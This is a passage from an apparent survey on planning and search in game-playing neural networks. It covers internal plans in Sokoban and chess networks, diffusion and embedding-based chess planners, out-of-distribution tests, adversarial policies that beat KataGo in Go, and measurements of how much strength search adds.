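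Still, a correct move in a middle layer does not amount to a usable skill, because nothing in the network indicates which layer to trust. Playing the layer 13 move would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 that the network currently solves.

Language models show similar gaps. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models to count ten repetitions of a word. Three failed, although a probe could read the correct count from their activations, and in each of them a late processing step wrote the wrong number. However, more repetitions also make the prompt longer, so the probe may have detected length rather than the count. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also reports that a model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one is readable inside it.

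An answer that a probe can read inside a model may not be a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe on models writing out their reasoning could identify the answer they were about to mention with over 90% accuracy in the later layers, but it identified their final answer with only about 20% accuracy, which was not clearly better than chance. The gap between internal and stated answers also varies with the task. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work that found almost no gap on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and other work in which false examples in the prompt overrode a correct internal answer.

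## Planning by repeated computation inside a network

Leela's network has to look ahead within a single pass, but some networks run the same layers repeatedly. The most detailed account of planning inside such a network comes from research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

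Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes by rewarding it for solving them. They gave it no rules, planning algorithm or expert to imitate. The network runs three layers three times before each action, and each repetition is called a tick. It also carries its activations over from one action to the next, so planning can continue across moves. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while a large network without this memory solved 96%.

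Running several ticks per action may matter less than the network's memory. A version with nine different layers, run once per action, learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of harder levels, compared with 91.5% for the version with three ticks.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, saying that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and improve with more time to think. To test the last property, they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The extra computation is therefore useful, but this test doesn't show what the network does with it.

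### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of the same type. One of their probes predicts, for each square, the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Another predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Each probe sees only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square, g, and gives a score to each of five answers k (up, down, left, right or never):

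score(k) = wₖ · g

The probe learns the vectors wₖ. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the network's input, so the activation probes weren't solving the levels by themselves.

On the grid, the predicted pushes form connected paths between boxes and targets. Some paths grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some levels, a short route appears first and is then replaced by a longer one that works. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the predictions became steadily more accurate, meaning that they agreed more with what the player later did. This doesn't directly measure whether the plan was good.

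To test whether the network uses these plans, they added a probe's vector to the activations on chosen squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

They built levels with a short route and a long one, added the "never" vector along the short route, and added a direction vector at the start of the long one. With this change in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The activations therefore guide behavior, at least in simple levels built for the test.

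### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism and could read the plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square forms a map of the grid, called a channel, and the three layers have 96 channels in total. In 59 of these, called path channels, high values mark the squares from which a box or the player will later move. Most path channels represent moves in a single direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

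If a box has to go right and then down to reach a target, the network first marks a few squares next to the box and the target. Small sets of weights, which the paper calls plan-extension kernels, then copy each mark to the next square along, forward from the box and backward from the target. Other kernels let a path turn, but they are weaker, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.

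A wall produces a negative value in the channel. The same kernels carry this value back along the path and erase the path's last few steps, so an alternative path can extend from an earlier fork. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Separate long-term channels store pushes that will cross the same square later, and this competition doesn't affect them.

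Interventions support this account. When the researchers made the values at certain walls positive, the network planned a route straight through them. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. After they strengthened the plan-extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had been trained only on 10 × 10 grids. They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they describe the reverse engineering as partial.

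It is less clear whether this process is internal search. An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. The later results make internal search more plausible, because the network can represent two routes at once and then keep one.

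However, the network seems to choose the route that first connects the box to the target, rather than evaluating each route. The shorter route usually connects first, but the researchers exploited this mechanism to make the player take the longer of two routes. Although the training reward penalizes every step, the path channels don't record route length. The 2025 paper still calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That label seems defensible for finding paths, but it relies on treating the path activations as a rough measure of value.

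### Extra time before the first push

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) examined why standing still helps. Six idle steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Without the delay, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it solved only with the delay. An early push can block the way for the remaining boxes. The delay gives the network time to extend its planned paths far enough to expose the problem.

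The player sometimes creates a similar delay by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level. Forcing six idle steps removed about 75% of these early circles. During circles, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching times in other games. Networks trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty replaced many of the circling moves with idle steps. Some circles may be accidental, but for most, the benefit of extra computation seems to outweigh the penalty, which would explain why training preserved the habit.

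### What an opponent changes

Sokoban is a hard planning problem, but nothing on the grid moves unless the player moves it, so the player only needs to find one sequence of pushes that solves the level. In chess, a plan has to work against the opponent's best reply to each move.

The Sokoban network works backward from targets. A planner that worked backward from the best reachable outcome in the same way would wrongly choose A in the two-move example from the start, because A can lead to +3. Minimax avoids this error by scoring each move by the opponent reply that leaves the player worst off, and nothing in the path channels does this.

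The Sokoban mechanism also relies on targets and walls visible from the start. In chess, checkmate can happen on many squares, and whether a line fails may depend on a reply the opponent has not yet chosen. A map of directions has no obvious way to store a different continuation for each reply. The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can produce a plan that improves with repeated computation and can recover from a dead end, but they provide much less evidence that a network would learn to calculate against an opponent in the same way.

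### Filling in a future by diffusion

DiffuSearch, a diffusion model by Ye and colleagues, applies repeated computation to chess. It represents the future as text containing the next move, the resulting board, the opponent's reply and so on, up to four plies. During training, the network learns to restore hidden parts of this text. Stockfish supplies the moves for both sides in the training data.

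To choose a move, the program starts with the entire future hidden and runs the network for 20 rounds. In each round, the network predicts text for the whole sequence, and the program keeps the most probable parts and hides the rest again. The present move can therefore change in response to the predicted future. After the last round, the program plays the first move.

Ye and colleagues compared this model with networks of the same basic design, all trained on positions from the same 100,000 games.

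| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning, one run | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Action values, one run per legal move | 1521 | 24.3% |
| Policy and value networks with 100 MCTS simulations | 1469 | 20.7% |
| DiffuSearch, 20 rounds | 1995 | 58.5% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2689 | 99.1% |

The gain of 528 points over behavioral cloning is large. The comparison with MCTS is less informative because the search relied on the weak state-value network from the same experiments, so 100 simulations added just two points. The result shows that diffusion can beat a poorly guided search, but it provides little evidence about whether diffusion can beat a well-guided one.

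A further experiment gives reason to doubt that the model gains its strength by searching. With 10,000 training games, a network that predicted only the current move matched Stockfish's choice 22.1% of the time, and the diffusion model matched it 41.3% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the later moves in the training data with random ones, paired with the boards those random moves would produce. Accuracy was still 39.5%. When they made both the moves and the boards random, accuracy fell to 22.7%.

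About nine tenths of the improvement remained when the predicted future contained no sensible play. The model seems to benefit mainly from learning how moves change the board, which could improve its representation of the present position without any planning. Good future moves added only 1.8 percentage points in this test. Adding rounds also helped only modestly compared with adding layers.

The predicted futures are also unreliable. In the model trained on 10,000 games, almost all first moves were legal, but only about half of the fourth moves were. More training data made the predictions considerably better.

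"Without search" is a fair description because no outside program explores a tree. Ye and colleagues prefer "implicit search", which seems generous for a model that produces one continuation. The model predicts an opponent's reply but doesn't compare several possible replies.

### A small tree scored by an embedding

Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, describe a chess program that plans in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a position. They trained a transformer on five million ChessBench positions so that positions with similar Stockfish evaluations have similar embeddings. They then averaged the embeddings of positions where White has a forced mate, did the same for Black, and subtracted one average from the other:

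a = μ(White) − μ(Black)

The program scores a position by the cosine similarity between the position's embedding z and this advantage vector, cos(z, a), so the network is a value network with an unusual output.

The program still has to generate future positions in the ordinary way, by making every legal move. It runs the network on each resulting board, keeps the three best positions and repeats the process from those. This is a beam search, and at six plies it is clearly explicit search, although the paper presents it as an alternative to deep search. The larger network's rating rose from 2115 at two plies to 2593 at six. Those ratings come from games against strength-limited versions of Stockfish, so they aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's 2299.

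Beam search can't return to a move it has discarded, so it may reject a sacrifice that looks bad for a ply or two and never reach the position that justifies it.

A follow-up paper, *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025), combined the embedding with minimax. With both programs limited to five plies, the larger network scored 107.5 points to Stockfish's 92.5 in 200 games. The paper attributes this result to the quality of the embedding, because the network's search tree contains at most 364 positions. But Stockfish examined only 338 positions on average at that depth, though occasionally more than 10,000.

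The figure of 364 also leaves out the positions that the program scores and then discards. A full tree has 121 positions to expand, each with about 30 legal moves, so the network must score roughly 3,600 boards unless some of them repeat. Keeping five moves instead of three added little strength, which is a more convincing result than the figure of 364. The embedding usually seems to rank a good move among its top three, which makes a narrow search practical.

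### A tree written out by a language model

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that writes out the search tree in its own output. Google DeepMind trained the model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on text records of chess and other board games. It is built like a language model but can't hold a conversation, because its training data contains only games.

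In its basic form, the model writes a list of legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning, and then its choice. This takes one call to the model but many forward passes. The basic model was rated 2923 on a scale where the DeepMind chess transformer scored 2926.

Schultz and colleagues trained their model to do what they call internal search by converting minimax trees into text and training it further on a mixture of these trees and its original data. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how deep to search. The model writes down its estimates for the current position, the boards that follow the leading moves, and its estimates for those boards. It then carries the results back to the first move. In one example, the model initially favours a move to d6. After examining the three leading moves one step further, it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

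The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. Its playing strength rose as the trees grew, up to four moves per position and a depth of two. Its ratings aren't directly comparable with a rating of 2923, because the researchers stopped these games once either side was 12 pawns ahead. The model didn't learn the quickest wins from the search examples, so it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

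Unlike DiffuSearch, this model can write out several replies to the same move and score the move by the opponent's best reply. The procedure falls outside the usual definition of explicit search because no outside program generates the positions, but calling it "searchless" would be misleading because the model does that work itself. It learned to carry out a search, while the networks trained on ChessBench learned only to predict the result of one.

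## Unfamiliar positions and adaptive opponents

Every position in ChessBench comes from an ordinary game between people, so even a test position that never occurred in training probably resembles one that did. Harder tests use kinds of positions that the training data never contained, or opponents that look for the network's mistakes.

### Chess positions that training left out

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a transformer with 270 million parameters by behavioral cloning, so it chooses a move in one forward pass. They used ChessBench but removed about 2.5 million of its 528 million positions. In the removed positions, one side had more pieces of some type than usual, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board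 and becomes another piece. The network receives no list of legal moves, so it can choose an illegal one.

The researchers tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed, and on some much stranger ones. One test set uses Chess960, or Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Another uses shuffles that the rules of Chess960 exclude. The strangest boards contain the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

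| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
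| Boards crowded with knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

On the knight boards, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal. This can't be luck, because only a small fraction of the moves it can output are legal in any position. It seems to have learned how each type of piece moves and to apply this to a third queen or a tenth knight. In the puzzles of the removed kinds, all four of its illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king.

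On the knight boards, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 2.0% of the time and chose one of its top ten moves 13.8% of the time, about as often as a player picking legal moves at random would. By a rough count, a typical knight board has about 65 legal moves, so the random player's rates would be about 1.5% and 15%. But White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves probably win, so the low match rate doesn't mean the network would lose.

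The results for extra pieces are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A side with three queens often has many winning moves, and the training labels treat all forced mates as equally good. Ruoss and colleagues broke ties between moves arbitrarily, while Stockfish normally ranks a quick mate above a slow one. Puzzles largely avoid this problem because only one move is clearly best. The network fully solved 54.7% of the puzzles of the removed kinds and 58.8% of ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the best evidence in the study that some tactical skill carries over.

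Match rates in the starting positions can understate or overstate how well the network plays. Only pawns and knights can move, so there are at most 20 legal moves. Stockfish and the network both rarely move a pawn by a single square, which leaves about 12 realistic choices. Several of these may be about equally good, so the network may choose a different move from Stockfish without playing worse. The high top-ten rates are no more informative, because a random choice among the 12 moves would fall in a top ten drawn from them about 83% of the time.

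In the Chess960 starting positions, 75% of the network's legal moves advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn by two squares, while Stockfish chose one of these moves in 28% of positions. The network seems to repeat moves from ordinary openings without adjusting enough to the arrangement of the pieces behind the pawns.

### Whole games in chess variants

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games against each. The tournaments included Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so the network played a related engine, Fairy-Stockfish, in that variant.

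| Game | Place among six players | Tournament score | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% | 1550 ± 45 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% | 1571 ± 51 |
| Horde | 6th | 15% | 1178 ± 68 |

The network's rating against the searching engines was about 200 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, so poor first moves can't be the cause. The unusual placement of the pieces presumably still mattered after those moves.

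In Horde, 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it won only 76 of 500 games. The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins with Black alone, but its results table implies 31 with White and 45 with Black. The researchers credit the network with learning that captures are good when it plays Black. That seems a modest adaptation, since captures are often good in ordinary chess too.

On Lichess, the ratings for standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so they play Chess960 less well too. This is plausible, but the opponents differed between the two variants. People were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the rest were against bots. The opponents' average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Lichess also rates each variant separately,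 so similar ratings don't show that the play was equally strong in both.

This network is far weaker than DeepMind's best. It learned by behavioral cloning and trained for the same number of steps, but on batches one sixteenth the size. A stronger network might adapt better, so the results are better evidence that a gap between legal and good play exists than that it must be this large.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

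A shuffled board is unfamiliar, but nobody arranged it to suit a particular network's weaknesses. An opponent can do that during a game. It helps to separate two measures of a player π, where score(π, σ) is its expected score against an opponent σ:

average strength = mean of score(π, σ) over the opponents in some pool

worst-case strength = minimum of score(π, σ) over all possible opponents

An Elo rating summarizes a player's average performance against a pool of opponents. The player's worst-case performance can be much lower, because a single successful opponent is enough to reduce it, even if that opponent is rare in the pool.

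A program that trains against itself can keep weaknesses that its opponent never exploits, because their games may never reach the positions it misjudges. Idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy, but real training only approximates this ideal.

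### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The clearest test comes from Go, in which players place stones on a board and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, uses a policy and value network to guide MCTS, much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and at a superhuman level with more than 128 visits per move, which is a small search for such a program.

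An adversary is a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. One such adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict the replies, which requires a runnable copy of the network but no access to its parameters. The adversary first faced early versions of KataGo, then the latest version, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

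The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass and let the game end while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. At that point, KataGo's value output still put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5%. A little search, at 32 visits per move, was enough to stop the attack, as was a rule against early passing.

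With that rule in place, the researchers trained a second adversary, which exposed a much more fundamental weakness. It places a small group of stones that seems lost and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, which the adversary gradually surrounds from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might find. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

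The fault is in the network's evaluation. In one hand-built position, the researchers broke the ring by swapping the colours of a few stones. The swap did not change the score, the best moves or which groups would survive, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently. KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested that such networks have trouble judging groups that form loops. These groups are rare in normal games, so self-play provides little practice with them.

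Against KataGo without search, the second adversary won all 1,048 of its games. It won 97% when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, 82% with one million and 72% with ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but that is enough to show that the attack works against a program far stronger than any person. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

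The adversary plays ordinary Go badly, even though its 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo under the Elo formula. An amateur on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public Go server. A single rating for each player can't represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

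### How search inherits a flawed evaluation

In the two-move example, search corrects a preference for A because the network gives the position after the opponent's best reply its true score of −5. If the network scored that position at +4 instead, more visits to A would make A look better until the search reached deeper positions that the network scores correctly. KataGo's search has this problem with rings. It can detect the danger once a line reaches the capture, but before that it relies on the network's faulty evaluation.

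Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. They also took five such positions from games that KataGo lost with one million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

Training against stronger searches also seems to have made the traps deeper. In games won by an earlier version of the adversary, the capture came an average of 6.4 plies after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In the final version's wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 plies.

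### People can learn the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

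Results in ordinary play against KataGo are very different. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The programs were probably different versions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between receiving two stones and giving nine is still very large.

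Top professionals have also learned of the method. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports that Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, said in a livestream that deliberately foolish-looking play can now beat the best Go programs, even when the programs receive nine handicap stones.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when the researchers trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits of search per move.

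Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. For one of these other defenses, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the current adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from processing the board in small neighbourhoods. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

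| Program under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer version | not reported | 78% |

All of these attacks use some form of ring. The transformer result suggests that convolution isn't the cause, which leaves self-play training as a likely candidate. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

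The defenses did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 days on one graphics processor, while training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe, but their programs learned to handle each variation of the ring without learning the general idea.

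They propose a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and consistently get a much better result, even if the program beats every professional in ordinary play. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

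### What this means for searchless chess

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Chess has no exact equivalent of a large ring of stones, so the attack wouldn't carry over. Chess networks might still share the general problem, because they also learn their evaluations from a limited range of positions, and a searchless player can't correct those evaluations by calculating ahead.

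Ruoss and colleagues caution that they can't rule out weaknesses that opponents might find through extensive repeated play, because after the opening their policy is deterministic and always gives the same move in the same position. An opponent with a copy of the network could therefore predict each reply exactly and search for a winning line by varying only its own moves.

The program slightly randomizes its opening moves on Lichess, but this would do little to protect it from a misjudgment that appears in many positions, like the misjudgment of ring-shaped groups in Go. The program rarely loses to people, which is good evidence that it plays well on average, but finding its worst case would take an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

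## What search still adds

A network without search makes more mistakes as the combinations it must find get longer. Miłosz and colleagues measured this for Chessformer on forced-checkmate puzzles, using 20,000 positions for each length from one to four moves and 4,465 for five. The network chose each move with a single forward pass, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

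| Mate in | Length in plies | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

A mate in five takes five decisions, so part of the decline comes from having more chances to go wrong. The last column is a rough correction for this. After the right first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four. If that position is about as hard as the mate-in-four puzzles in the test, dividing 58.0% by 77.2% gives the accuracy on the first move, about 75%. On this estimate, the network still gets worse at choosing a move when the mate is further away.

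Chessformer's accuracy falls gradually as mates get longer. Diogo Cruz put the limit of look-ahead in an older Leela network near the seventh ply, but Chessformer still solves most mates in five, which take nine plies. It runs again before each move, so it doesn't have to calculate the whole line at the start. How steeply accuracy falls also depends on the choice of puzzles. Lichess's mate-in-five category includes some longer mates, which Miłosz and colleagues left out. A conventional engine normally finds a forced mate in five almost at once, because checks leave the opponent few replies to examine.

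### The argument from complexity

Theory gives a reason to expect some limit. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) extended chess to n × n boards, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with n, whatever method a program uses.

The computation in a forward pass grows much more slowly with board size. Chessformer has one token per square, and each attention layer compares every square with every other, so an n × n board would require n² × n² = n⁴ comparisons per layer. An exponential function eventually overtakes any fixed power of n, so no single network with a fixed number of layers can play perfectly on boards of every size.

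The theorem implies very little about ordinary chess. It describes how the required computation grows with board size n, and doesn't give a number of layers that would be too few when n is 8. Shannon's dictionary of about 10^43 positions would allow perfect play on the ordinary board without any search. It is too large to build, but the number of steps needed to look up a move would not be the obstacle.

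The theorem also rules out perfect play on every board by a search program whose thinking time grows only as a fixed power of n, so it doesn't distinguish networks from engines with limited time to move. It also concerns perfect play in the hardest positions, whereas a strong player only has to make better moves than its opponents, so measuring how much search adds on a real board takes experiments.

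### Retraining a network for searchless play

Some of the gap between searchless and searching players might come from how the networks learn. Chessformer learned to imitate a search's visit counts in positions from games between searching programs. Those counts suit a player that can calculate the follow-up. Miłosz and colleagues then trained Chessformer further through self-play without search.

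They ran 1,024 games in parallel and sampled each move from the network's policy output. After a move a takes the game from position s to position s′, training uses the change in the value output:

A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player whose turn it is. The opponent moves next in s′, so the player's own expected score there is 1 − v(s′). If the network's estimate is 0.50 before a move and 0.40 for the opponent after it, then A is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10, and training makes the move more probable. When a game ends, the real result replaces the estimate.

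This procedure has an obvious weakness, because the network learns only about moves that it tries. Once a good move's probability gets close to zero, nothing will bring it back. When the researchers trained a version with no safeguard, it ended up putting 99.9% of its probability on one four-ply opening. To prevent this, they added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had considered plausible:

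penalty = β × Σₐ π₀(a) log( π₀(a) / π(a) )

π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one, and β sets the strength. Suppose the original network gave a sacrifice 20%. If the new network gives it 10%, that move adds 0.14 to the sum, but if the new network gives it 0.1%, the move adds 1.06. The sacrifice therefore stays probable enough for self-play to keep testing it.

Miłosz and colleagues trained each version for 2,000 steps, or about two million positions. Some versions used an adaptive temperature, which makes the network play its highest-probability move more consistently once the game is nearly decided. Others replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the usual way to encourage exploration, which rewards the network for spreading probability over all legal moves. A control version learned from puzzle solutions and played no games.

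| Version | Accuracy, 100,000 puzzles | Accuracy, puzzles rated 2400 or more | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.7% | 62.2% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with the penalty and adaptive temperature | 94.9% | 62.7% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with the entropy bonus and adaptive temperature | 94.9% | 62.3% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

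The best results are gains of about 17 Elo points and about one percentage point on puzzles, though they come from different versions. Accuracy on mates in four rose from 77.2% to 81.4% with the penalty and adaptive temperature.

Retraining with the penalty and adaptive temperature mostly corrected near misses. It corrected about 41% of the errors where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network chose a wrong move, the right one was its second choice. This fits the evidence that Leela networks sometimes find a winning move and then override it.

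A gain of 17 points is much smaller than what even a brief search adds. Imitating a search may do a searchless player little harm, or 2,000 steps of fine-tuning may be too few to undo the effects. Miłosz and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, describing their fine-tuning as an adjustment of the network. They also trained each version only once, so repeating the training might change the order of the leading versions.

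### Puzzle accuracy and playing strength

The network trained on puzzle solutions had never seen the test puzzles, so its higher accuracy reflects real tactical skill. But in 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the losses to the choice of training positions, because the puzzles did not prepare the network for the situations it reaches in its own games.

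The entropy bonus produced a similar split between puzzle solving and playing strength. At its highest setting, without the adaptive temperature, the network solved 83.1% of DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. Leela's older convolutional policy solves almost the same share, 82.1%, but its rating in the Chessformer tournament was only 278 points below Chessformer's. The entropy version was 576 points below. The ratings come from different tournaments, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap of about 300 points between two networks with nearly equal puzzle scores.

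Puzzle scores are therefore reliable for comparing the strength of networks only when the networks learned from similar data. After a new kind of training, testing whether a network has become stronger requires having it play whole games.

### How much strength each search budget adds

The most direct way to measure the value of search is to keep the network fixed and change only the amount of search. Braun (2026) did this in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* with a network of 6.3 million parameters that learned chess from self-play in two and a half days, on hardware rented for $43.

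| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy only | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | +798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | +469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | +189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | +137 |

The ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited in how many positions it could search, so they aren't on the same scale as DeepMind's. The individual figures are also rough, since matches against a second opponent gave a rating 128 points lower at 100 simulations. But the first hundred simulations clearly bring a huge gain, and further simulations bring steadily smaller ones.

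Search should help a stronger network less, because the network makes fewer mistakes to correct. This fits the results of the revised DeepMind tournament, where 400 simulations per move added 566 Elo points to a Leela network and 882 to AlphaZero's weaker policy network.

The gap was even larger in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero at 5185 with search and its network alone at 3055. With a single pass per move, the network was close in strength to AlphaGo Fan, the searching program that had beaten the European champion two years earlier, in 2015, and was rated 3144. But search still added 2,130 points to the new network. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would score about five points in a million games against the full program, so the size of the gap depends on results against players of intermediate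 strength.

### Trading training for thinking time

A developer can also make a player stronger by training it for longer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training makes up for a given reduction in search in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved copies at many stages of training. He then tested some of them on the 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

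Using ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play to reach the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. This held until the search tree contained only the current position.

Jones was surprised that training computation and computation during play could so easily replace each other, because he had thought that gaining strength took much less computation during play. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions that might arise.

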